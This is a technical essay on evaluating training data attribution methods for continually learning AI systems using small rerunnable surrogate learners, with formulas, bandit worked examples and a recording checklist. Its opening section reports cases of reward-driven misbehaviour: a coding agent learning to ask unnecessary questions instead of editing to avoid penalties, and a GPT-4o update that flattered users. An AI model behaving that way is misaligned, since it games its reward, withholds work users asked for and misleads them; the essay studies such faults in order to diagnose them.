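# Testing data attribution methods on small retrainable learners when the production system cannot be retrained

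## Why test attribution methods on a small copy of a learning system?

Training data attribution estimates how much particular pieces of training data changed a machine learning model's behaviour. Engineers have used it to select training data, find mislabelled examples and work out compensation for copyright holders. Most attribution methods come from work on models that are trained once, on a fixed dataset, and could be retrained with enough money. Some deployed systems instead keep learning from their users, and nobody can rerun their history to check an attribution method's scores. Researchers can check the methods indirectly on a small learner of the same kind, which they can rerun many times. They can remove data from its history, see which methods predict the effect, and then decide how far to trust those methods on the large system.

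### A coding agent that learned to avoid editing

Composer is a coding agent, a language model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code on request. Its maker, Cursor, trained it partly on its own users, by reinforcement learning (RL): the model's actions earn rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post of March 2026, describe the loop. Cursor served the current version of the model, collected billions of tokens of user interactions with it, turned the users' reactions into rewards, adjusted the model's weights (its numerical parameters), ran the result through a set of tests and deployed it. A cycle took about five hours. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the product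 Grok Build that November.)

At one point Composer began responding with clarifying questions when it should have attempted an edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so a question was safer than an edit when a request was risky. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing falls steeply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

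They had found a faulty rule, which was the right kind of explanation for this fault. But an operator will sometimes want to know which interactions pushed the model towards the habit. Perhaps one group of customers punished bad edits far more harshly than the rest, or one week of unusual traffic had most of the influence. In either case, the operator could drop or reweight those data and leave the reward alone. It is also possible that no interaction stands out as faulty. In Composer's case, the most influential ones may well have been ordinary sessions in which a user rightly rejected a bad edit.

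OpenAI has published two similar investigations, but ChatGPT is only partly a continual learner. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update was one of a handful of separate rounds of training over about a year. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling such a model during a chat that it did well does not change its weights, because the training happens in big chunks before deployment.

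The second investigation shows how much an operator can learn without any attribution method. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which suggested a loop in which one model's rewarded outputs became later training data. The evidence that the reward signal contributed to the habit is strong, but OpenAI does not describe repeating the training without the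 suspect examples, so how much each batch of them contributed remains a guess.

Recommender systems come closer to constant learning. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) and *TAGR* (2026) describe two advertising recommenders at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, each serving over 400 million users and training continually on small batches of fresh feedback. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender that, during a live experiment, received an update every ten minutes and typically learned from events less than an hour old. The streaming service Tubi updates its model less often. *TubiFM* (2026) describes daily retraining on recent viewing, starting from an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), so viewing from well before the recent window can still shape the model through those weights.

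### What attribution estimates

Behind most attribution methods lies a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if a certain item had not been in its training data? Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the ideal answer for a single item as

$$\tau_{\text{LOO}} = f(z_q, \theta^*(D \setminus \{z_m\})) - f(z_q, \theta^*(D)).$$

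Here $D$ is the training data, $z_m$ the item removed, and $\theta^*(D)$ the weights that training on $D$ produces. The query $z_q$ is the situation of interest, and $f$ is a number that measures the behaviour in it. For Composer, $z_q$ could be a risky edit request and $f$ the log probability that the reply is a question. A negative $\tau_{\text{LOO}}$ would then mean that the model asks less without the item, so training on the item had made questions more likely. $\tau_{\text{LOO}}$ is called the leave-one-out effect. Any change measured this way is a retraining effect, whether one item is removed or a thousand.

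Training also depends on chance, for instance on the order of the training items. Bae and colleagues therefore define the behaviour to explain as an average over the random choices in a training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) extends this idea by treating training as a draw from a distribution of possible models, so that removing an item shifts the whole distribution. An operator with one deployed model has a single draw and usually wants to explain that model.

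### Why nobody can rerun the production system

The first reason is that retraining a production system to test attribution takes too much computation. Measuring leave-one-out effects requires one rerun per item, and Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025 (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Testing a single day's requests one at a time would therefore take over 400 million reruns of everything that followed. Removing items in groups takes far fewer reruns, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that retraining-based methods still usually require tens of thousands of training runs. A system on Composer's schedule could go through about 1,750 updates in a year, and each of those runs would have to repeat most of them.

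An operator may also have deleted some of the training data because users asked for it or because a storage period ran out. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) study attribution by outsiders who lack the model, its settings or the computing power, but they assume throughout that the outsiders have the training data. Without the data, they argue, the task breaks down. A company that has lost part of its logs has the same problem with its own product.

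Even a complete log of interactions would not be enough to reproduce the original run. The final weights also depend on the initial weights and on how the items were batched and ordered, so the operator would need a record of these too. If the operator reruns the system without one interaction and gets a different model, part of the difference comes from the missing interaction and part from random variation between runs. Averaging over many reruns separates the two, but takes much more compute.

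The last obstacle is that a retrained model would need new responses from users. Jain explains that Tab's training method needs suggestions sampled from the model being trained. Each update makes the old samples out of date, so Cursor has to deploy the new model and observe how users respond. Removing one interaction from the history would slightly change the next model, which would then show programmers different suggestions, and nobody has a record of how they would have responded. Simulated users could fill this gap only roughly, since Jackson and colleagues name modelling the user as the greatest difficulty in building simulated environments for Composer. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that the problem is more basic than missing records, because "what would have happened" has two defensible meanings here. Log replay keeps all later data as recorded, while recollection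 lets the altered learner gather its later data anew.

### The main families of method

The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on item $z$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in many small steps in the direction opposite the gradient. The Hessian, $H$, is the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move, or how sharply the loss curves.

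**Repeated retraining** measures the counterfactual directly. Leave-one-out is the simplest version. A more efficient version, datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from which items each subset contained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that each item's coefficient is its estimated influence. These methods can't be used on a production learner for the reasons above, but on a small learner their results can be used to judge the other attribution methods.

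**Influence functions** replace the rerun with a calculation at the final weights. Give item $z_m$ a slightly different weight in the training objective and ask how far the optimum moves. A first-order approximation, extended to complete removal, gives

$$\text{change in } f \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m),$$

where $N$ is the number of training items. The two gradients measure how closely the item and the behaviour pull on the same weights, and the inverse Hessian corrects for curvature: a pull along a direction in which the loss is nearly flat moves the optimum a long way. For neural networks $H$ is enormous and may have no inverse, so practitioners approximate it and add a small constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal, called damping. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique optimum. Bae and colleagues point out how badly this suits sequential learning.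 If a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, the formula has no place for the order, and it treats the final weights as optimal for both, although the model may have forgotten much of the first.

**TracIn** follows the run as it happened. At each of several saved checkpoints it multiplies the gradient for the query by the gradient for the training item, weights the product by the learning rate (the size of the training steps at that point), and adds up the results:

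$$\tau_{\text{TracIn}} = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla f(z_q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta_t).$$

If $f$ is the loss on the query, a large positive sum suggests that training on the item helped with the query. The method doesn't use a Hessian, so it is simpler but ignores curvature. It needs checkpoints saved during training, so an operator who kept only the latest model cannot use it in this form.

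**TRAK** (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) treats the trained network as a linear model near its final weights, uses random projection to compress the gradients into far fewer dimensions, and computes something close to an influence function from the compressed gradients. It then averages the results over a small number of separately trained models to reduce the effect of chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats the TRAK paper's finding that the method is comparable in quality to datamodels and needs much less computation. But a production system that learns continually normally has only one training history, so there are no separately trained models to average over.

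**Unrolling** differentiates through the training steps. If item $z_m$ enters the update at step $k$, a small change in its weight shifts the next set of weights and every set after it. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies this shift by $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $H$ the Hessian on that step's batch, so later learning can shrink or enlarge an early item's effect. Unrolling is appealing for continual learners because it accounts for when an item arrived. Exact unrolling needs every intermediate set of weights from step $k$ onwards. Bae and colleagues' method, Source, divides the run into segments, treats the gradients and the Hessian as statistically steady within each one, and needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments).

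**Similarity search** ignores the training process. It turns the query and all the training items into lists of numbers and returns the items nearest to the query. This is fast and often enough for finding where a phrase came from. But *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that, for images, visual similarity does not necessarily imply counterfactual influence. Similarly, the rejected edits that may have taught Composer to ask questions need not resemble questions.

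### The procedure in four steps

All the methods except retraining are approximations, and each rests on assumptions that a continual learner is likely to break somewhere. Working out on paper how much the breakage matters is hard, hence the experiment:

1. Build a small continual learner that resembles the production system in the respects that seem to matter, and record everything a rerun requires. This is the surrogate learner.
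2. Remove or reweight chosen data, rerun the learner, and measure how its behaviour changes. Do this many times.
3. Have each attribution method predict those changes without seeing the reruns, and score the predictions, most often by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between predicted and measured behaviour.
4. Decide what the scores justify concluding about the methods on the production system.

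For the Composer problem, the surrogate might be a small model that chooses between editing and asking. A tenth of its simulated users would punish bad edits severely. Deleting those users' sessions and rerunning the learner shows how much of the habit they caused. A good attribution method should give about the same figure from the original run alone.

The second step is far more demanding than the others, so some evaluations use an easier test instead. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), which studies attribution in learners that train in sequence, includes one. The test uses ten classes of task, ranks 900 candidate training examples for each test example, and counts a candidate as relevant if it belongs to the same class. A method that only recognised the class would score perfectly, even if removing the candidates changed nothing. Bae and colleagues point out more generally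 that the connection between such tests and counterfactual prediction is often unclear.

Researchers have studied each of the four steps in some setting, but no published study seems to have carried them out together for a continual learner. The first three steps end in a measurement, but the fourth is an inference about a system on which nobody can make that measurement.

### What "calibrating" a method can mean

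Calibrating attribution methods on a small learner can mean three different things. The first is choosing a method. For example, if unrolling beats TracIn on the small learner, that is a reason to use unrolling in production. This requires only that the methods rank in the same order on both systems.

Another reason to use a small copy is to set a method's options, such as the damping $\lambda$, the number of checkpoints, or the size of TRAK's projection. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the options of several common methods on two image classifiers and a small language model, scoring each combination against 50 retrained models. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. The best settings also differed between tasks. Computing scores from the model after five passes through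 the data worked best for a small network reading handwritten digits, but poorly for a larger image classifier. Values tuned on a small copy therefore may not suit the production system.

Sensitivity to settings also complicates the choice of method. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK does badly with a large projection when damping is low, but does better with a large projection than a small one when damping is set well. A comparison at default settings could easily reject the better method. Anyone using a surrogate to choose between methods should first tune each one on the surrogate, and should plan to set the options again for production using a procedure that needs no retraining, such as the one Wang and colleagues propose for damping.

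The third use of a surrogate is to learn how a method's scores correspond to real effects. If an influence function gives a batch of interactions a total score of 0.8, removing the batch might cut Composer's unnecessary questions by half or by a hundredth. A rank correlation can't be used to distinguish these cases, because multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. On a surrogate, one can plot scores against measured changes and fit a curve. It is doubtful that the curve holds elsewhere, because the scale of a score depends on the learning rate, the damping and the number of training items, all of which are likely to differ in production. This mapping seems the least likely of the three to carry over, but it is the one an operator needs in order to say how much of a habit some set of data caused.

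### Proxy models and surrogate learners

Small models already have another use in attribution, as proxies whose attribution scores serve as estimates of a larger model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained proxies on the same dataset as the target model. The estimates worked well when the proxy and target belonged to the same architecture family, even at different sizes. They failed when the architectures were mismatched, even if the researchers queried the target and trained the proxy to imitate its answers.

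A surrogate learner need not share any training items with the production system, and its interactions may all come from simulated users. The operator uses it to judge an attribution method and has no further use for its scores after the experiment. The method must then run on the production system's own data, gradients and checkpoints. The surrogate therefore does not reduce the resources that attribution needs in production, and it cannot help if the operator lacks the records the method requires.

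The two uses can succeed or fail independently. A small model's scores might match a large model's item by item while both are wrong about what removing the data would do, because the same faulty approximation produced both sets. The small model would then be a good proxy but provide no evidence that the method works. Conversely, tests on a surrogate might correctly show that unrolling works on learners of a certain kind, even though the surrogate's weights have nothing in common with the production model's. One can defend a proxy by comparing scores for the same items on the two models, but defending a surrogate requires showing that methods which predict retraining effects on small learners also predict them on larger and different ones. Each learner in such a study contributes only one comparison of the methods, however many thousands of items it trained on.

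## What is the correct answer when a learner influences its own later data?

An operator who reruns a surrogate learner without some of its data has to choose between log replay and recollection before scoring any attribution method. Suppose a small editing agent learns on Monday from an edit that a user rejected, and the operator removes that lesson. Log replay gives the altered agent Tuesday's recorded sessions, while recollection lets it gather new ones. The two reruns can disagree about how much the rejected edit mattered, and even about whether it helped or harmed. An attribution method that predicts one result well may therefore predict the other badly.

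### Two definitions

Rege divides a learner's history into rounds, numbered 1 to $T$. In round $t$ the learner has an interaction $z_t$, such as one editing session. The probabilities of the possible interactions depend on the history so far and on the learner's current state $\theta_t$ (for a neural network, its weights). The learner then updates its state by a rule $U_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t).$$

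The number $w_t$ scales how much the learner learns from the interaction. It is 1 in an ordinary run. At 0, the interaction still takes place but the learner does not learn from it. A function $F$ measures the behaviour of interest in the final learner, $\theta_{T+1}$.

To attribute behaviour to round $t$, change that round's weight from 1 to $1+\epsilon$ and leave the others at 1. With $\epsilon = -1$ the change suppresses the update completely. Write $\theta^{\epsilon}$ for the altered learner. The log replay effect pushes it through the recorded history $z_{1:T}$:

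$$\Delta^{\text{replay}} = F\big(\theta^{\epsilon}_{T+1}(z_{1:T})\big) - F\big(\theta_{T+1}(z_{1:T})\big).$$

Recollection keeps the record only up to and including round $t$. Call that part $h$, and call whatever follows it a continuation, $c$. The ordinary learner produces continuations with probabilities $Q^{0}(c \mid h)$ and the altered learner with probabilities $Q^{\epsilon}(c \mid h)$. The recollection effect is the difference between two averages:

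$$\Delta^{\text{recollect}} = \sum_c Q^{\epsilon}(c \mid h)\, F\big(\theta^{\epsilon}_{T+1}(h,c)\big) - \sum_c Q^{0}(c \mid h)\, F\big(\theta_{T+1}(h,c)\big).$$

Rege calls this the conditional interventional effect. It matters that $h$ stops exactly at round $t$. If the definition also fixed what came afterwards, the altered learner could not gather different data, and the result would be log replay again. If $h$ stopped earlier, the definition would average over the possible events in round $t$, and the operator could no longer ask about the rejection that did happen.

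For a very small change in weight, the rate at which $F$ changes with $\epsilon$ is called the influence. The expected final behaviour is a sum of probabilities times values, so by the product rule its rate of change has two parts:

$$I^{\text{recollect}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[I^{\text{replay}} \mid h\big] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F\big(\theta_{T+1}(h,c)\big).$$

The expectation averages the replay influence over the continuations that an ordinary run might have had. In the sum, $\dot{Q}$ is the rate at which each continuation's probability changes with the weight. Log replay leaves the sum out. The sum is zero if the learner doesn't affect its later data, as with a model that forecasts the weather and learns from each day's temperature. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same final behaviour.

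### A bandit with two rounds

A two-armed bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Here $p_t$ is its probability of pulling arm 1 in round $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward, either 1 or 0. Rege has the learner update the logit of this probability, $\ell_t = \log(p_t/(1-p_t))$, by a step that depends on the arm it pulled:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \ell_t + \eta\, w_t R_t / p_t & \text{after pulling arm 1,} \\ \ell_t - \eta\, w_t R_t / (1-p_t) & \text{after pulling arm 0.} \end{cases}$$

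The step size is $\eta$. A reward makes the learner more likely to pull the arm that produced it, and the update is larger if the learner rarely pulls that arm.

Suppose the learner starts at $p_1 = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.5. Arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time, and arm 0 gives one 90% of the time. In the first round, the learner happens to pull arm 1 and get a reward. This lucky reward makes the worse arm look good, so suppressing the update ought to help.

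In the ordinary run, the lucky reward adds $0.5/0.5 = 1$ to the logit, which raises the probability of arm 1 to 0.731. With the update suppressed, the probability stays at 0.5. The second round has four possible outcomes. A final policy that pulls arm 1 with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $0.2p + 0.9(1-p)$. The last two columns give this expected reward for each outcome.

| Second round | Chance, ordinary learner | Chance, altered learner | Final reward, ordinary learner | Final reward, altered learner |
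|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.388 |
| Arm 1 pays nothing | 0.585 | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.550 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.388 | 0.550 |

To take one cell, suppose arm 0 gives a reward in the ordinary run. The logit falls by $0.5/0.269 = 1.859$, from 1 to $-0.859$. The probability of arm 1 is then 0.298, and the expected reward is $0.9 - 0.7 \times 0.298 = 0.692$.

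The ordinary learner's average final reward, calculated from its own chances and rewards, is 0.450. Expected replay combines the ordinary learner's chances with the altered learner's rewards, because the altered learner trains on data that the ordinary one gathered. This gives 0.566, an improvement of 0.115. Recollection uses the altered learner's chances and rewards, and gives 0.607, an improvement of 0.156.

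The missing 0.041, about a quarter of the recollection effect, comes from the second pull. Without the misleading lesson, the learner tries arm 0 half the time instead of 27% of the time, so it is more likely to learn how good arm 0 is.

The 0.115 is an average over all four outcomes, so an operator with a single log wouldn't see it. If arm 0 produced a reward in the recorded second round, log replay gives an improvement of 0.020. If neither arm did, it gives 0.162, which makes the same lucky reward look about eight times as harmful.

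### Opposite signs

In that example, both effects show that the update did harm. Rege uses the same kind of bandit with different numbers to prove that one effect can show harm when the other does not. Arm 1 is now the better arm and always gives a reward. The learner starts with a 0.25 probability of pulling arm 1, pulls it, and receives the reward. The first step size, about 0.275, is just large enough to raise that probability to 0.5. The second step size is much larger, at 1.5 (the proof needs more than 1), and arm 0 gives a reward nearly as often as arm 1, at a rate of 0.9. $F$ denotes the final probability of choosing arm 1.

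That probability averages 0.523 in an ordinary run. Suppressing the first update raises it to 0.528 under expected replay but lowers it to 0.296 under recollection. Learning from a reward on the better arm therefore looks very slightly harmful under log replay but very helpful under recollection.

The replay result comes from the division by $p_t$ in the update rule. Without the first lesson, the learner starts the second round with a 0.25 chance of pulling arm 1. If the recorded second round is a win on arm 1, the update adds $1.5/0.25 = 6$ to the logit, whereas the ordinary learner adds 3. The altered learner overshoots the ordinary one and becomes more likely to pull arm 1. Recollection includes this overshoot but gives it less weight, because a learner with a 0.25 chance of pulling arm 1 usually pulls arm 0. It usually wins there, and then almost never pulls arm 1.

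The paper's main text gives a different explanation for the reversal, in which the learner pulls the worse arm, gets no reward, and so shifts towards the better arm. This can't happen under the stated rule, which multiplies every step by the reward. A reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so suppressing the update would change nothing under either definition. The proof in the appendix uses the rewarded pull described here and is valid.

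The reversal also requires very large updates. A single reward in the second round raises the ordinary learner's preference for arm 1 from 50% to 95%. A production system that changed this much after one interaction would be hard to use, so the example is better read as a proof that the definitions allow the signs to differ than as a prediction about large models.

### Getting recollection answers from logs

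The distinction is older than training data attribution. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studied the system that places advertisements beside Bing's search results. An engineer can test a new image classifier on stored images, because the images and their correct labels don't depend on the classifier. But a new rule for placing ads changes what users see, and the log doesn't record what they would have clicked on under that rule. Bottou and colleagues argue that replaying a log works only if the engineer knows every causal dependency between the change and the thing measured. For ads, those dependencies include users' behaviour, which is unknown.

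Rege asks whether a great deal of replay could make up for this. It could not, even for an analyst who knew the probability of every possible continuation in an ordinary run and the result of replaying each one at every weight, which is more than any operator has. In the counterexample, the first interaction is always the same. Normally it leaves the learner in state 0, and changing its weight by $\epsilon$ leaves the learner in state $\epsilon$. The second interaction is a 1 or a 0, and the learner's final state copies it. A learner in state $\theta$ gets a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$, where $\gamma$ is how strongly the environment reacts to the learner.

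In an ordinary run, $\theta$ is 0, so the second interaction is a fair coin flip whatever the value of $\gamma$. Every log replay effect is zero because the final state copies the recorded interaction. The analyst therefore cannot distinguish an environment with $\gamma = 0$ from one with $\gamma = 4$ from these results. However, suppressing the first update leaves the probability of a final 1 at 0.5 when $\gamma = 0$ and reduces it to 0.018 when $\gamma = 4$.

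The way out is to assume something about how the learner affects its data. Split each interaction into a context $x$ (a request), an action $a$ (the learner's reply) and a reward $r$. Suppose that the learner's state affects only the choice of action, through known probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, and that requests and rewards depend on the learner only through the recorded history. When one divides the altered learner's probability of a continuation by the ordinary learner's, everything about the users then cancels and only the action probabilities remain:

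$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta^{\epsilon}_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

Weighting each ordinary continuation by $\Lambda$ turns an average over ordinary runs into an average over recollected ones. In the first bandit example, the weight is $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$ if the learner pulls arm 1 in the second round and $0.5/0.269 = 1.859$ if it pulls arm 0. Multiplying the ordinary probabilities by these weights gives the altered learner's probability of 0.5 for each arm, and therefore the full 0.156, without any new pulls.

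This requires overlap, meaning that every continuation the altered learner might produce must have had some chance of occurring in the ordinary run. The analyst must also know the update rule and be able to compute $F$ for the altered learner from the logged distribution. Rege shows that the logs no longer determine the answer if requests or rewards respond to the learner in some other, unknown way. A coding agent might meet these conditions as long as users react only to the replies they see. It would violate them if programmers decided which tasks to bring to each new version after reading its results on tests run outside the log.

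A more serious difficulty is that the theorem uses the distribution of ordinary runs, but an operator has only one run. Suppose that arm 0 gave a reward in the only recorded second round. The weighted estimate of the altered learner's final reward is then $1.859 \times 0.712 = 1.32$, although no policy in this bandit can achieve more than 0.9. These errors cancel only when averaged over many runs. Longer histories make the problem worse because the ratios for each action multiply. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 later actions gives a weight of about 21,000.

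Bottou and colleagues made reweighting work on a production system. They multiplied the score that an ad needed for a prominent position by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. They then reweighted these pages to predict the effect of an 18% cut in the required score, and the prediction closely matched measurements on separate traffic where they had made the cut. They discarded the few pages with the largest weights and widened the error bounds to account for this.

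They could average over millions of cases because they treated each page as a separate trial. This assumes that ads on one page don't change how users or advertisers behave later, so they asked what would have happened without such reactions. For training data attribution, the difficulty lies entirely in these later reactions, because a learner's whole history is a single trial when each round depends on the ones before it.

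Another technique gets a learner's own later data out of a log, if the logging system chose its actions at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) applies it to Yahoo!'s choice of news articles. The tested algorithm goes through the log and picks an article for each visit. If its pick matches the article that the visitor really saw, it receives the recorded click or non-click and learns from it. Otherwise it skips the visit. Under the right conditions the algorithm learns from the same distribution of data that it would have met live, so a suppressed update can change what comes next. (Bandit researchers call this method "replay", which is unfortunate here, since its purpose is closer to recollection.)

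With $K$ articles to choose from, the method keeps only one in $K$ records. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) describes a side effect that it calls time acceleration. The learner gets through the log in far fewer steps, so if readers' interests drift, they seem to drift much faster. The method is unworkable for a language model in this form, because two long replies would almost never match.

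### When the gap is small

Rerunning a system on its own log is far easier than any of this, so it is useful to know when log replay is close enough. Rege proves that in the two-armed bandit the gap between recollection influence and expected replay influence shrinks with the square of the step size, provided that the ordinary policy always keeps each arm's probability at or above some minimum $c$ and that no step size exceeds $c/(1-c)$. The influence itself generally shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so log replay misses a smaller fraction of it as the step size shrinks.

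The first bandit example doesn't meet these conditions, which at its step size of 0.5 would require both arms to keep a probability of at least one third. With a step size of 0.05, the same arithmetic gives an improvement of 0.0170 under expected replay and 0.0175 under recollection. Replay therefore misses 3% of the effect, compared with 26% at the larger step size.

Small steps don't settle the matter for a system that learns for a long time. If $F$ changes by at most $M$ per unit change in the final probability, the proof bounds the gap by

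$$\frac{M\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\; \eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u.$$

At a constant step size, the bound grows with the square of the number of rounds remaining. Halving the step size and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged. The theorem gives no guarantee for a production system that takes very many tiny steps.

There is a little experimental evidence from larger learners. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning and measured the effects of retraining when later data was gathered anew. They predicted these effects with and without a term for the shift in later data, and the term made almost no difference to accuracy. On a simulated four-legged robot, the LDS was 0.192 with the term and 0.191 without it.

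I would not lean on this much.

The experiment covered only two rounds of training, so the shift in later data could affect training only once, and both versions predicted the measured effects poorly, with scores near 0.19. Liu and colleagues also prove that the extra term stays relatively small over many rounds, but the proof assumes a learning rate that keeps falling after the round in question, and a system meant to go on learning may well not have such a learning rate.

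### Letting later data respond for a while

A range of compromises lies between log replay and full recollection. Rege lets the altered learner influence its data for $L$ rounds after the change. From then on, an unaltered copy of the learner with the same history chooses the actions, and the altered learner keeps updating on the resulting data until round $T$. Setting $L = 0$ gives expected replay, and setting $L = T - t$ gives full recollection.

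The error from stopping after $L$ rounds is exactly the sum of what the omitted rounds would have contributed to the gap. It has an upper bound:

$$\big| I^{\text{recollect}} - I^{(L)} \big| \le B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s\, V_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u.$$

Here $B$ limits how far the change in weight first moves the learner, and $\rho_u$ limits how much the update in round $u$ can magnify that displacement. $S_s$ is how sharply the data in round $s$ change when the learner is displaced, and $V_s$ is how much the outcome of that round can affect the final behaviour. A round contributes to the gap only if the learner is still displaced by then, the displacement changes the round's data, and that change affects the final behaviour.

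Whether truncation is worthwhile depends on the $\rho_u$. If every update shrinks the displacement by 10% and the other quantities stay constant, then over a long run, including 22 rounds of response removes about 90% of the bound. If updates preserve the displacement, each extra round removes only its own share of the bound, and if they enlarge it, the late rounds may matter most. Nobody is likely to know these constants for a large neural network, but an operator can measure the effect on a surrogate at several values of $L$ and see where it stops changing.

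### Stating the question

Much of the apparent disagreement between attribution studies comes from differences in what they estimate. Rege reduces these differences to three choices: the unit whose effect is estimated, what happens to later data, and the quantity measured at the end. The unit may be an item of content wherever it appears, or a single occurrence of it. This distinction matters in a continual learner because the same complaint from the same user can change the model a great deal when it is new but hardly at all later.

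*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits attribution to a single round of training, where the data are already fixed, because tracing the effect through later data collection is hard.

| Work | Unit | Later data | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One record from the current round | None, since attribution stops at the end of the round | An action's probability, or an estimate of reward, in a nearby checkpoint |
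| Liu and colleagues | One occurrence in a training batch | Gathered anew | An estimate of the final policy's reward |
| Rege | One occurrence | Gathered anew | Any chosen measure of the final learner |

The correct treatment of later data depends on what the operator wants to decide. Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her sessions, and the company plans to retrain from an old checkpoint on everyone else's. The later sessions already exist and the company will reuse them, so log replay gives the effect it needs. If the company wants to know whether it should have excluded her sessions from the beginning, it needs recollection, because the product would have behaved differently without them and users would have reacted differently.

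Explaining a habit in a deployed model, such as Composer's unnecessary questions, is harder to classify. Log replay uses the actual history that produced the model, while recollection averages over histories the model might have had. But if the habit reinforced itself, with cautious replies leading to data that encouraged more caution, log replay holds that later data fixed and leaves out the early sessions' role in producing it. Recollection would therefore be better for an operator who wants to know how the habit started.

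### What a surrogate can measure

If a surrogate's data are a fixed log, rerunning it can measure only log replay effects. More logs or reruns don't change this, as the coin example shows. The exceptions are logs with known, sufficiently varied action probabilities, which allow reweighting or matching, but these methods add noise or require more data, as described above.

The operator can measure both effects on a surrogate that learns from a simulated environment. The operator saves the learner and the environment just after round $t$, makes one copy of the learner with that round's update and one without it, and lets each copy gather its own data until training ends. The recollection effect is the difference between their final behaviours, averaged over many repetitions. To measure the replay effect, the operator records the data gathered by the copy with the update and trains the other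 copy on them, instead of letting it gather its own.

Recollection takes more runs to measure than expected replay, even in the first bandit example. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 300 independent runs of each version for recollection, compared with about 40 pairs of runs for expected replay, because both runs in a replay pair share the same second round, which cancels much of the chance variation. Measuring both effects lets the operator distinguish between two reasons for a low score. TracIn and unrolling, in their usual forms, treat the later data as fixed. If such a method predicts the replay effects well but the recollection effects badly, its approximation is sound but it omits the learner's influence on its own data. If it predicts both badly, the approximation itself is probably at fault.

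## How is a small replayable learner built?

Restarting a learner from just after round $t$ requires its weights, the optimizer's running averages, any pending feedback and the state of the simulated users. All of these affect later rounds, so if one is missing, the rerun diverges from the original even when the operator removes no data.

The running example is again the small editing agent, now a language model with about 160 million weights. It works through 20,000 sessions in order and updates its weights after every 16, for a total of 1,250 updates.

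### What to record

An exact rerun needs all of the following:

- the initial weights and the optimizer state. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients, so an item also affects later steps through these averages
- the order of the items, their grouping into batches, and the learning rate at each step
- the random seeds, both for training and for sampling the learner's replies
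- the raw interactions, plus the preprocessing code that filters them, splits them into tokens and turns reactions into rewards
- the contents of any replay buffer, and which items the learner drew from it at each step
- interactions that are still waiting for feedback
- the rules for resets and rollbacks, and the times at which they took effect
- the software versions and the hardware.

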